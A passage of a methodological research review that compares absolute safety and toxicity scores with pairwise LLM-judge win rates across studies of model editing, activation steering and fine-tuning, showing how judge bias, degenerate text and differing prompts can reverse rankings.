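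Unstable verdicts on close pairs also matter more when comparing a model with its lightly edited copy than on a leaderboard, because most of the pairs are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons on which judges are least consistent often matter least for recovering a ranking of models. That is reassuring when the models differ widely in quality, but less so when they are nearly the same.

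A fine-tune that changes the model's tone affects almost every answer, so s is close to 1. If it changes nothing else, the win rate is q. For example, if a fine-tune only makes answers more assertive, and the judge picks the more assertive answer 80 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model gets a win rate of 80 per cent with no change in its harm rate. The win rate can also make a safer model look worse than the original. If a fine-tune repairs 4 per cent of the answers and makes the rest more hesitant, and the judge picks the hesitant versions 35 per cent of the time, the win rate is about 38 per cent.

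Tripathi and colleagues produced a similar effect on a small leaderboard. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench by Elo ratings, rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive, and ranked the models again. Under pairwise judging, the three models rose sharply. The shifts were smaller when the researchers calculated the ratings from single scores converted into wins and losses. As before, the rewriting model may have improved the answers in other ways, but the same rewritten answers gained much more under pairwise judging than under single scoring.

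The evaluation format has also changed which training method looked better. In *Peering Through Preferences*, models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation compared their answers with a reference answer, but not when it scored each answer from 1 to 7. The study's human annotators gave denser answers higher ratings when scoring them singly but favoured accuracy when comparing them. At least for people, comparing answers side by side can draw attention to substance, so absolute scoring is not always less affected by style.

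## Safety edits and steering measured both ways

Several studies of safety edits and activation steering report both an absolute safety score and a pairwise win rate. Readers can use one to check the other only if both measure the same modified model, on the same prompts and against the same alternative. Researchers often change one of these between the two measurements, so the results may agree by coincidence or disagree for reasons unrelated to the metrics.

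### The ProFS projection edit

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS, a safety edit that removes directions associated with toxic text from a model's weights. The researchers ran 500 pairs of texts, each with one toxic and one non-toxic text, through the model and recorded one activation vector per text at each layer they meant to edit. They then subtracted the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair, which should cancel much of what the two texts have in common. The differences form a matrix T⁰ with one row per pair, and the edit follows in three steps.

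The first step is centring. The researchers average the vectors of the non-toxic texts to get a mean vector μ, and remove from every row of T⁰ its component along μ:

T = T⁰ (I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²)

Here I is the identity matrix. The tokens closest to μ in GPT-2's vocabulary are commas and common words such as "the" and "and", which the model needs in order to write anything.

Next, a singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of what remains in T. The first k of them, v₁ to v_k, span what the researchers take to be the toxic subspace, and the matrix P projects onto it:

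P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ

For GPT-2 they set k to 2. Both directions matched swear words and insults, while the next two matched general topics such as politics.

The last step changes the weights:

W_edited = (I − P) W

W is the weight matrix that produces the output of a layer's feed-forward block. After the edit, that output has no component along any of the k directions. Suppose there is one direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the block would have produced (5, 10). The component along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10, or 11. Subtracting 11 times v leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along v is zero.

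Uppaal and colleagues gave each model 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify. GPT-2's score fell from 48.0 to 26.8 after ProFS and to 36.4 after DPO, even though DPO used 2,000 training pairs and ProFS used 500.

The win rates come from a different experiment. The researchers applied both methods to Mistral 7B, a larger open model, using 500 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from HH-Golden. This dataset covers helpfulness as well as harm. GPT-4o mini then compared each changed model's answers with the original model's. ProFS had a win rate of 78.2 per cent and DPO 74.1 per cent.

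Both metrics rank ProFS above DPO, but the results can't be used to check each other because the models, training data and prompts all differ. (The researchers also measured Mistral 7B's toxicity, but on a different edited model, whose edit was based on the toxic pairs.) ProFS's 4.1-point lead in win rate is also small. Uppaal and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and it would not be statistically significant with fewer than about 830 independent comparisons per method.

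The win rate is hard to interpret as a measure of safety because the judge was told to consider more than harmlessness. GPT-4o mini saw both answers and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10, considering harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The format is pairwise despite the numeric scores, because each score can depend on the other answer.

To validate the judge, GPT-4o mini, the researchers ran it on the training pairs from HH-Golden, where it agreed with the dataset's labels 93.2 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in HH-Golden, while the rejected ones come from an older dataset. A judge from the same family as GPT-4 could score well by recognising GPT-4's fuller and more polished style. The check shows that GPT-4o mini can tell good answers from clearly weaker ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can compare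 two versions of Mistral 7B, neither of which writes like GPT-4.

Uppaal and colleagues also had the judge compare the edited and original models' responses to harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset sorted by type of harm. The edited model's win rate ranged from 56 per cent on mental manipulation to 88 per cent on cybersecurity, with an average of 74 per cent over 19 categories. Every rate is a multiple of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 comparisons per category. That would give a margin of error of about 12 points, so most of the differences between categories could be due to chance.

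Two of the published examples show that the edited model can win with very different kinds of answer. One user asked how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission. The original model warned that this might be illegal and then began to list the steps, while the edited model replied only that it couldn't be done. The judge chose the edited answer, and a classifier that detected the steps would also have rated it safer. Another user wanted to steal colleagues' bank logins with a fake website. The original model answered that this was impossible because of encryption. The edited model's answer included "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed", and the judge chose it. Neither answer gives any instructions, so a harm classifier might well have labelled both harmless, and the original model's answer was, if anything, more discouraging.

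### Low toxicity from broken text

The ProFS study's most useful result for judging classifier scores comes from a failed version of the edit. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the centring step, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 9.9, far below the full method's 26.8. But perplexity roughly tripled, and the model began to write nonsense, including one continuation that was mostly the characters "c0" repeated.

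| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS on layers 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.9 | 94.9 |
| ProFS on all 24 layers | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| ProFS on layers 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |

The damage occurs because, without centring, the edit removes the direction for commas and common words before it removes anything toxic. The researchers found that this direction, μ, is almost identical to the first singular vector of the uncentred matrix T⁰. If k was still 2, the edit could have removed only one other direction, so this edit, which had the lowest toxicity score, would have removed less of the toxic subspace than the full method did.

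Detoxify gives nonsense a low score because it learned to find abuse, and a string of random characters contains none. This alone could explain the result. Suppose an edit turns a share g of the continuations into nonsense that scores zero, and leaves the others exactly as toxic as before. The new score is:

new toxicity score = (1 − g) × old toxicity score

A g of 79 per cent would be enough to lower the score from 48.0 to 9.9 with no reduction in toxicity among the continuations that still make sense. One published sample fits this account. Given the opening word "Holy", the properly centred model continued with "School of Medicine", while the broken model continued with a swear word.

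Damage does not always lower the toxicity score. When the researchers edited only the first ten layers, perplexity rose to 38.4 and the toxicity score rose to 74.6. Editing all 24 layers raised perplexity further but left the toxicity score about where it started. Researchers therefore can't correct for broken text by assuming that true toxicity is always higher than the score.

The toxicity score did detect a real failure on fluent text. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of the training pairs, DPO produced a model with a toxicity score of 51.4, worse than the original model's 48.0, while perplexity hardly changed. ProFS still lowered the score to 28.2, because swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its row in T⁰ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged.

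The uncentred edit is easy to reject because its output is visibly broken. Partial damage is harder to interpret. Uppaal and colleagues also tested DExperts, which uses two helper models to adjust the probability of each word as GPT-2 writes. It cut the toxicity score to 13.9, about half that of ProFS, but raised the perplexity of its output, as measured by a larger GPT-2 model, from 18.5 to 26.4. Some of the lower toxicity may come from less natural text, but we can't tell how much from the two averages. Finding out would require reading the continuations, or at least scoring each one for toxicity and fluency and looking at the fluent ones separately.

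The researchers did not run their pairwise judge on the uncentred edit. A judge asked for the better answer would presumably reject a string of "c0"s, but one told to consider only safety might prefer it to a toxic continuation. Pairwise comparison therefore guards against rewarding unusable output only if the instructions also require a usable answer.

Another safeguard is to label broken, or degenerate, text separately. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusing harmless requests and towards complying with harmful ones. They counted a vector as successful on a prompt only if some steering strength produced the intended behaviour in text that was not degenerate. With one poorly chosen set of examples, their vector failed on 41 per cent of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B because the text was degenerate. A classifier with only two labels, harmful and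 harmless, would probably have counted most of those answers as harmless. Their labels come from a single LLM judge, Gemma 2 27B, and their standard errors account for the choice of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes.

### One judge in both formats

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scored coherence separately from the behaviour they wanted to change. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes from users or to dismiss people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

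They compared three methods that use the same direction in different ways. Uniform steering adds a fixed vector to every token's activations. The other two change a token's activations only if they fall on the wrong side of a boundary along the direction. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves those activations to a fixed point on the right side. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects them across the boundary, so activations close to the boundary move only slightly.

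GPT-oss-120B graded each answer individually from 0 to 100, once for honesty or compassion and once for coherence. The researchers then chose the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty or compassion score while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coherence that the model had with a well-behaved system prompt.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence in honesty test | Compassion | Coherence in compassion test |
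|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target steering | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

One combined grade would not have been enough, as the second row shows. The dishonest answers had a coherence of 94, almost the same as the honest ones, so the judge could separate how well an answer was written from whether it was true.

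To check that the results did not depend on absolute scoring, the researchers also ran pairwise tournaments. The same judge compared two answers to one prompt, in random order, and picked the better one based on the intended behaviour and coherence. Each tournament covered one steering method at several strengths, plus the two unsteered models. The resulting Elo ratings ranked the strengths in nearly the same order as the absolute scores.

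This comparison comes closest in this section to changing only the format, since the model, the steering settings and the judge stayed the same. It is good evidence that the choice of strength did not depend on grading answers one at a time. But it can't reveal a mistake that the judge, GPT-oss-120B, might make in both formats, such as mistaking a long display of sympathy for compassion. The tournaments were also fairly easy, because the unsteered models lay more than 50 points apart on the absolute scale, and amplification of small differences matters most when answers are close. None of the tournaments compared the three methods with each other, so they don't test whether uniform steering restores more compassion than mirror steering.

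Answer length could have influenced the judge in both formats. Under uniform compassion steering, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at the highest strengths. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so most of these must have reached or come close to the limit. But answers kept roughly their usual length under honesty steering, under the two selective methods, and when the researchers steered a Qwen model instead. The compassion score in the table comes from a lower strength, before the sharp increase, but a win-rate comparison at the higher strengths would be between answers of very different lengths.

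Herbster and colleagues had better support for their choice of layer, from a measure that did not rely on the judge. They used numerical representations of the text to compare the steered answers with those the model gave with a well-behaved prompt. Similarity peaked at about the same layers as the judge's scores, around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion.

The study's appendix contains a reversal between an absolute score and a win rate. The researchers repeated the experiment with a system prompt that told the model to insult people. They scored the steered answers for non-toxicity and separately used AlpacaEval to compare the steered and unsteered models on general instructions.

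| Method | Non-toxicity score | Coherence | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | 85.0 | 90.5 | 6% |
| Target steering | 83.1 | 93.9 | 44–51%, depending on strength |
| Mirror steering | 79.0 | 91.4 | 49–53%, depending on strength |

Uniform steering has the highest non-toxicity score and by far the lowest win rate. Its non-toxicity lead over mirror steering exceeds the margin of error, but its lead over target steering does not. A researcher who saw only the non-toxicity scores would pick the method that made the model much worse for ordinary use. The coherence score would not have revealed this damage, because the judge assigned it on the same 42 abusive test cases. Uniform steering is applied equally strongly to harmless prompts and prompts that invite abuse, and the damage appears only on the harmless ones.

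The reversal does not show that pairwise comparison is the more sensitive format. The prompts differed, and the researchers measured non-toxicity at layer 26 but the win rate at layer 29. The difference in layer may account for some of the collapse. Absolute tests on ordinary prompts also detected damage. Target steering gave the highest honesty score in the main experiment, but it lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 82 to 66 per cent. Mirror steering, which gave the lowest honesty score, lowered accuracy by only about three points.

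Absolute scores can also disagree with each other. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice until 41 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, then steered it towards honesty. Target steering raised its score on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 46 to 79 per cent, well above the 56 per cent it scored before fine-tuning. But 24 per cent of its answers to the unrelated questions were still misaligned.

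### SEDATE's classifier results and win rates

Basu, Das and colleagues (October 2026) used both trained classifiers and an LLM judge to evaluate their method, SEDATE, on the same set of harmful questions. SEDATE looks for neurons that are active on harmful text in each of seven languages and monitors their average activation while the model writes. If the average passes a threshold, SEDATE dampens those neurons and adds a steering vector that points towards harmless text. If the activation stays high for too many steps in a row, it discards the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

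Basu and colleagues tested SEDATE on seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 labelled individual answers as safe or unsafe. Gemini 3.6 Flash compared pairs of answers and was told to choose the safer one or, if both were equally safe, the more relevant, coherent and concise one. The averages and win rates below are calculated from the published figures, with each tie counted as half a win.

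| Model | Average fall in unsafe answers | Won / tied / lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 48 points | 81% / 9% / 10% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 37 points | 69% / 13% / 18% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 30 points | 78% / 17% / 4% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 24 points | 57% / 13% / 30% | 64% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6 points | 41% / 51% / 9% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 4 points | 73% / 17% / 10% | 82% |
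| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 4 points | 53% / 32% / 16% | 69% |

SEDATE does better on both measures for every model, but the measures differ on which models it helps most. On the base version of Qwen, which was not trained to follow instructions, the share of unsafe answers fell by 24 points and the win rate was 64 per cent. On the instruction-tuned version, the share fell by only 4 points, but the win rate was 82 per cent. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the fall in unsafe answers and the win rate is 0.43, which could easily be due to chance.

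Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of baseline. The classifier results compare SEDATE with the unmodified model, while the judge results compare it with "safe prompting", which wraps each question in reminders to answer responsibly. According to a third measure, a cost model trained to score harm, those reminders helped the Qwen base model more than almost any other. The baseline was therefore stronger for Qwen, so we would expect SEDATE to have a lower win rate there.

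But the opponent doesn't explain the 82 per cent win rate. The reminders barely changed the instruction-tuned Qwen's cost scores, so its answers with and without them were probably about equally safe. If the judge had compared answers only as safe or unsafe and called everything else a tie, the earlier formula would give a win rate of about 52 per cent for a 4-point difference in harm. A win rate of 82 per cent would need a difference of more than 60 points. Most of SEDATE's wins on this model must therefore reflect something other than Llama Guard's label. The judge may have distinguished degrees of harm between answers that Llama Guard labelled alike, which would be an advantage of comparison. Or it may have decided on relevance and conciseness, as its instructions allowed when both answers were equally safe, and a short fixed refusal does well on conciseness.

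The win rates could also reflect bias in the judge. Basu and colleagues told Gemini to answer "[A]" if the baseline was better and "[B]" if SEDATE was better, so the prompt revealed which answers came from the new method. They also asked it to work through whole spreadsheets of answers and add a column of verdicts. They told it to ignore the order of the answers but do not report swapping the order. A bias toward the named method or its position would raise the win rate on all seven models without affecting Llama Guard's labels.

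People also judged 70 pairs from the Llama base model, in random order and without labels. SEDATE's answer was safer or equally safe in 76 per cent of pairs and at least as coherent in 66 per cent. Because these figures combine wins and ties, they don't give a win rate. With ties counted as half a win, SEDATE's win rate for safety could be anywhere from 76 per cent, if there were no ties, to 38 per cent, if there were no wins, which would mean that people found safe prompting safer. The study also combines the judge's wins and ties, which can hide a relatively low win rate. On Aya Expanse, SEDATE won or tied 91 per cent of comparisons, the second-highest figure of the seven, but the separate counts give it the second-lowest win rate.

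Basu and colleagues divided each answer's cost by its number of tokens so that length would not affect the result. But this cost model gives safe answers negative scores, so the division favors short refusals over longer answers that are just as safe. A 20-token refusal with a cost of −10 scores −0.5 per token, while a 100-token safe explanation with the same cost scores −0.1. Dividing by length therefore helps methods that fall back on a fixed refusal.

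Every question in the test was harmful, so none of the three instruments measured how SEDATE affects performance on harmless text. In separate tests, reading comprehension and mathematics scores barely changed for most of the models, because the threshold keeps the method inactive on ordinary text. Summarising news was the exception, with Aya Expanse's score for overlap with reference summaries falling from 29.8 to 24.6. The researchers attribute such losses to articles about crime and violence, which can activate the same neurons.

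### Steering strength and side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects across 23 methods, including activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning. Its test suite, SteerScope, used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and up to 500 target concepts, most of them unrelated to safety. GPT-4o-mini graded single answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, addressed the user's instruction and were fluent. Other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

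Yang and colleagues found that no activation-steering method made a model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing larger side effects. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Within a method, the effect and the side effects generally grew together as the strength increased. A single score at a single strength therefore can't show which of two steering methods is better, because the one with the larger effect may have been run at a higher strength. The researchers instead plotted the effect against the side effects over each method's whole range of strengths.

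When they needed one number per answer, they took the harmonic mean of the concept score C, the relevance score I and the fluency score F, and set it to zero if any of the three was zero:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that expresses the concept clearly and stays on topic but is not fluent scores 2, 2 and 0. The ordinary average of these scores is 1.33, but the overall score is zero. If a harmlessness score replaced C, the nonsense from the uncentred ProFS edit would also get zero, however low its toxicity. Researchers can therefore detect broken text with absolute scoring, without pairwise comparison, if they score each answer's fluency.

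The prompts still limit what such a score can detect. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the steered models often expressed the target concept as strongly as before, but their answers became less relevant and less fluent. Judged by a safety score alone, the intervention would have seemed to transfer well.

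## Fine-tuned models that the two kinds of metric rank differently

Fine-tuned models can also rank differently when the metric changes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., ICLR 2025) scored the same fine-tunes on a large set of safety tests and on Arena-Hard. The models with the best safety scores tended to have low win rates, and the paper concludes that LLM judges prioritize style over safety. The data show the reversal, but the explanation is less certain because the two scores came from different prompts.

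### Six fine-tunes on two benchmarks

Arena-Hard compares each model with an early GPT-4, and its standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") as a contrasting measure. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and has 152,380 questions. Every question has a reference answer, so a model's score doesn't depend on another model's answers.

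Twelve of the 19 benchmarks make up the safety score. They contain about 129,000 questions, and the published margin of error, 0.27 points, is what one would get if all the questions counted equally. If they do, BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes, makes up 45 per cent of the score, the over-refusal test XSTest 0.3 per cent, and the harmful requests in StrongREJECT 0.2 per cent.

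All six models started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Three were supervised fine-tunes, each on a different dataset: Tulu-SFT-Mix, a broad mixture of instruction data; UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations; and Magpie, a set of questions and answers that an already aligned model generated from an empty prompt. The other three were the same fine-tunes after a round of DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4.

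| Fine-tune | Safety score | Arena-Hard win rate | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 50.6 | 4.3% | 25.5 |
| Tulu + DPO | 51.0 | 12.4% | 24.5 |
| Magpie | 43.9 | 18.0% | 23.6 |
| Magpie + DPO | 48.9 | 40.8% | 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 47.9 | 9.2% | 23.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 48.5 | 13.8% | 21.4 |

Tulu has the second-best safety score and the lowest win rate. Magpie without DPO has by far the worst safety score and the second-highest win rate. The Spearman rank correlation between safety and win rate is −0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant.

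In this table, the win rate and the safety score both rank each DPO version above the fine-tune it came from. But they disagree on which model is better in nine of the 12 pairs trained on different starting datasets.

DPO improved Tulu and Magpie equally against GPT-4 on the Elo scale, but it raised Magpie's safety score much more. It added 8 points to Tulu's win rate and 23 to Magpie's, but both gains come to 199 Elo points because the same Elo gain changes a win rate less when it is close to zero. The safety score rose by only 0.4 points for Tulu and by 5.0 for Magpie.

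For UltraChat, the metrics may not agree even on the direction of change. The paper's first table lists a safety score of 48.5 for UltraChat with DPO, but a second table lists 46.8, which is lower than the 47.9 before DPO. The model's other scores are the same in both tables. The second table lists 48.5 for IPO, a related training method, so the difference may be a copying error. If 46.8 is used instead of 48.5, the rank correlation becomes −0.43, and the metrics agree on two of the three DPO steps.

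The second table compares DPO with four other methods that learn from preferences, all applied to UltraChat.

| Preference method | Safety score | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 4.4% |
| ORPO | 43.1 | 11.5% |
| KTO | 47.4 | 10.6% |
| RDPO | 47.4 | 13.6% |
| DPO | 46.8 | 13.8% |
| IPO | 48.5 | 15.7% |

The starting model's win rate also differs between the tables, at 9.2 per cent in one and 4.4 in the other. All five methods raised the win rate, but only IPO raised the safety score. KTO and RDPO each lost half a point of safety score, which a second training run might reverse, but ORPO's loss of 4.8 points is less likely to be chance variation between runs.

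World knowledge fell at every DPO step in the first table while the win rate rose. Feuer and colleagues propose that one model is better aligned than another if it scores higher on all three of knowledge, instruction following and safety, a standard that none of the DPO versions meets.

### What the judges rewarded

To find out what explained the win rates, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt to require separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict. They ran the new prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and correlated each criterion with the overall score across models. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

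The near-perfect correlation between style scores and overall verdicts may arise because a judge that prefers an answer also gives it a high style score, rather than because style drives the verdict. The prompt defined good style as varied and conversational, with lower marks for long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The published sample from Magpie with DPO, the top-scoring model, opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists largely of lists and ends by wishing the user good luck. If the judges had applied this definition, that model should have scored badly on style. Style was also the last criterion in the prompt, just before the overall verdict, which may have strengthened the correlation.

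GPT-4o's individual verdicts support this reading. In a factor analysis of 12,000 of them, scores for correctness, completeness and style rose and fell together, which suggests that the judge was scoring one general impression. Safety was almost unrelated to the other criteria and shared only about 4 per cent of its variance with the common factors. Feuer and colleagues find this troubling, but most of the models had nearly identical safety scores on Arena-Hard, probably because its questions seldom create an opportunity for harmful answers. When almost every answer ties on safety, that criterion can't affect the ranking, however much weight the judge gives it.

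In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues deliberately degraded every answer from Magpie with DPO, in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. Making the wording repetitive lowered the model's score by 8 per cent, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13 per cent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic by 96 per cent. These reductions are relative, so a win rate of 40.8 per cent would fall to 35.5 per cent with the factual errors and to 1.6 per cent with the sarcasm.

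However, the changes differed greatly in size. In the published example, the factual error reverses one piece of advice about preparing data in a long answer with dozens of other points, while the sarcastic version changes the tone of nearly every line. An answer with one mistake may still be better than GPT-4's, so a loss of 13 per cent doesn't show that the judge ignored the mistake. The result for compression is more informative, because compressed answers lost nearly two thirds of their score even though the published example keeps most of the original's points and, according to the judge's prompt, short answers typically score higher on correctness and conciseness.

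None of the alterations made an answer harmful, so the claim that judges put style ahead of safety rests on the correlations, which come from questions where safety hardly varied. Researchers could test the claim directly by adding dangerous instructions to otherwise identical answers and measuring how much less the judges favour them. In the closest result so far, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges often favoured a copy of an answer with an apology added, even though any harmful content was still there.

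### Separating the metric from the questions

The SOS-Bench safety score is an absolute score, but it isn't a harm rate from a classifier. Tulu leads Magpie by 6.7 points before DPO. If the score counts every question equally, a 15-point lead on BBQ, which tests for stereotyping, would be enough to produce that gap even if the two models answered every harmful request in the same way. Arena-Hard's prompts are requests such as how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. A model can be good at answering these and bad at avoiding stereotypes, so the two metrics can rank models differently even if the judge makes no mistakes, just as two perfectly measured edits swapped places in the earlier example.

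A further test used eight leading models instead of the fine-tunes and compared Arena-Hard with LiveBench and HELM, which mostly measure general ability against reference answers. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. So Arena-Hard's low agreement with static tests was not limited to safety. With only eight models, however, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

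All the judges and models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Feuer and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning experiments on Mistral 7B and found weaker correlations but the same overall trends. They did not report doing the same for the DPO stage.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used the same questions for both rankings, though they measured correctness rather than safety. The questions came from five benchmarks with known answers, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, short factual questions, school mathematics and mixed reasoning. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark. A small open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the reference answer and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with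 the models' ranking by accuracy.

The rankings were very similar. On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs were in the wrong order. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own family made little difference. This is strong evidence against the view that pairwise judges can only rank style. It also suggests that the questions, or the instruction to judge correctness, account for part of the gap between Arena-Hard and the static tests. The study can't separate those two explanations from a third, that its models differed far more in ability than six fine-tunes of one model do.

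Remeli and Hardt also had the same judges label each answer separately as correct or incorrect. Averaged over the benchmarks, the judges ranked the models about equally well in both formats. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, Kendall's correlation with the accuracy ranking was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.76 for single labels. With OpenAI's stronger o3, it was 0.81 for comparisons and 0.85 for single labels. Format mattered most when the judge could answer few of the questions itself. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9 per cent. It put 20 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order when comparing answers and 38 per cent when labelling them singly. Comparison helped three of the four weak judges in this way, all except Gemma 3 27B.

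In more than half of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the verdict couldn't depend on which answer was correct. When Remeli and Hardt used only those pairs, the correlation was still 0.68, down from 0.80. This is partly because of what they call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Less accurate models did this more often, so a judge that penalised repetition tended to favour the more accurate model. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding repetition to one cut its chance of winning from 65 to 29 per cent. When only one was correct, the repetition had no clear effect.

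A judge that relies on appearance can still rank unrelated models well, partly because the models that write tidy answers also tend to write correct ones. An intervention can spoil that ranking. Fine-tuning can teach a model to stop repeating itself without correcting any of its errors, and the judge would then favor it on every pair that correctness doesn't decide. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons, which is roughly what DPO on GPT-4's preferences produces.

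This problem could affect more of the pairs in a safety comparison. In the accuracy benchmarks, exactly one answer was correct in about a quarter to a third of pairs. If an original model gives harmful answers to 6 per cent of prompts and a fine-tune to 2 per cent, independently of each other, exactly one answer is harmful in about 8 per cent of pairs. In the other 92 per cent, the judge must either call a tie or choose on some basis other than whether an answer is harmful.

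### Separate verdicts on each criterion

When a judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, readers don't have to guess which qualities raised an overall win rate. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* to compare several ways of training LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. They began with supervised fine-tuning and then applied DPO, KTO, ORPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. They also tried generating 16 answers and keeping the one that the same reward model scored highest, without further training. Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it better, worse or equal on each criterion.

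Each answer is compared with a reference answer, but for harmful requests the result is in effect a harm rate. The reference answers to these requests were all meant to be safe, so an answer could be worse on the harmful compliance criterion only if it was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers on two test sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The last two columns give the share of answers to ordinary questions in AlpacaEval that were at least as factual or as concise as the reference.

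| Training | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, DataAdvisor | Factual | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58% | 91% | 62% | 53% |
| Best of 16 | 54% | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| ORPO | 39% | 50% | 64% | 53% |
| KTO | 31% | 37% | 66% | 38% |
| DPO | 13% | 3% | 63% | 32% |
| PPO | 18% | 0.4% | 59% or 66% | 58% or 17% |

(PPO has two figures in the last columns because the paper's appendix tables contradict each other. The paper's conclusion that PPO best balances brevity with helpful refusals depends on which conciseness figure is right.)

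Excluding PPO, the models' ranking for conciseness is almost the reverse of their ranking for safety. The supervised model complied with most harmful requests but gave short answers, while the DPO model complied with few and gave long ones. An overall ranking would have to weigh safety against conciseness.

The mix of prompts could determine which model wins, even with one judge and one format. Suppose a judge compares answers to harmful requests by harmfulness and answers to ordinary questions by conciseness. On the BeaverTails and AlpacaEval figures, DPO would have the higher share of wins and ties only if more than 32 per cent of the prompts were harmful requests. On a benchmark such as Arena-Hard, which isn't designed to provoke harm, this judge would rank the supervised model first, although it is much more dangerous. If the judge compared answers to ordinary questions by factual accuracy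 instead, it would slightly favour DPO whatever the mix.

The columns are not equally reliable. Three annotators agreed with the judge on 98.4 per cent of verdicts about harmful compliance but only 63.2 per cent of those about conciseness. The first figure may overstate the judge's reliability, because the annotators labelled answers from four stronger models. Those models may seldom have complied with harmful requests, so nearly every label could have been the same. The drop in harmful answers from 58 to 13 per cent is far too large for such doubts to matter. However, some of the gain over the supervised model comes from the data rather than the method, because that model was trained without safety data, whereas the other methods used a mixture that included it.

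The best method also changed with the starting model. The DPO version of LLaMA-7B gave far fewer harmful answers than the KTO version. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training on Alibaba's Qwen2 and applied the same criterion, the DPO version gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of the requests in each of the two test sets, against 17 and 16 per cent for the KTO version. So when a classifier study favours one fine-tuning method and a win-rate study favours another, a difference in starting models may be enough to explain the disagreement.

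### Two judges on the same corrections

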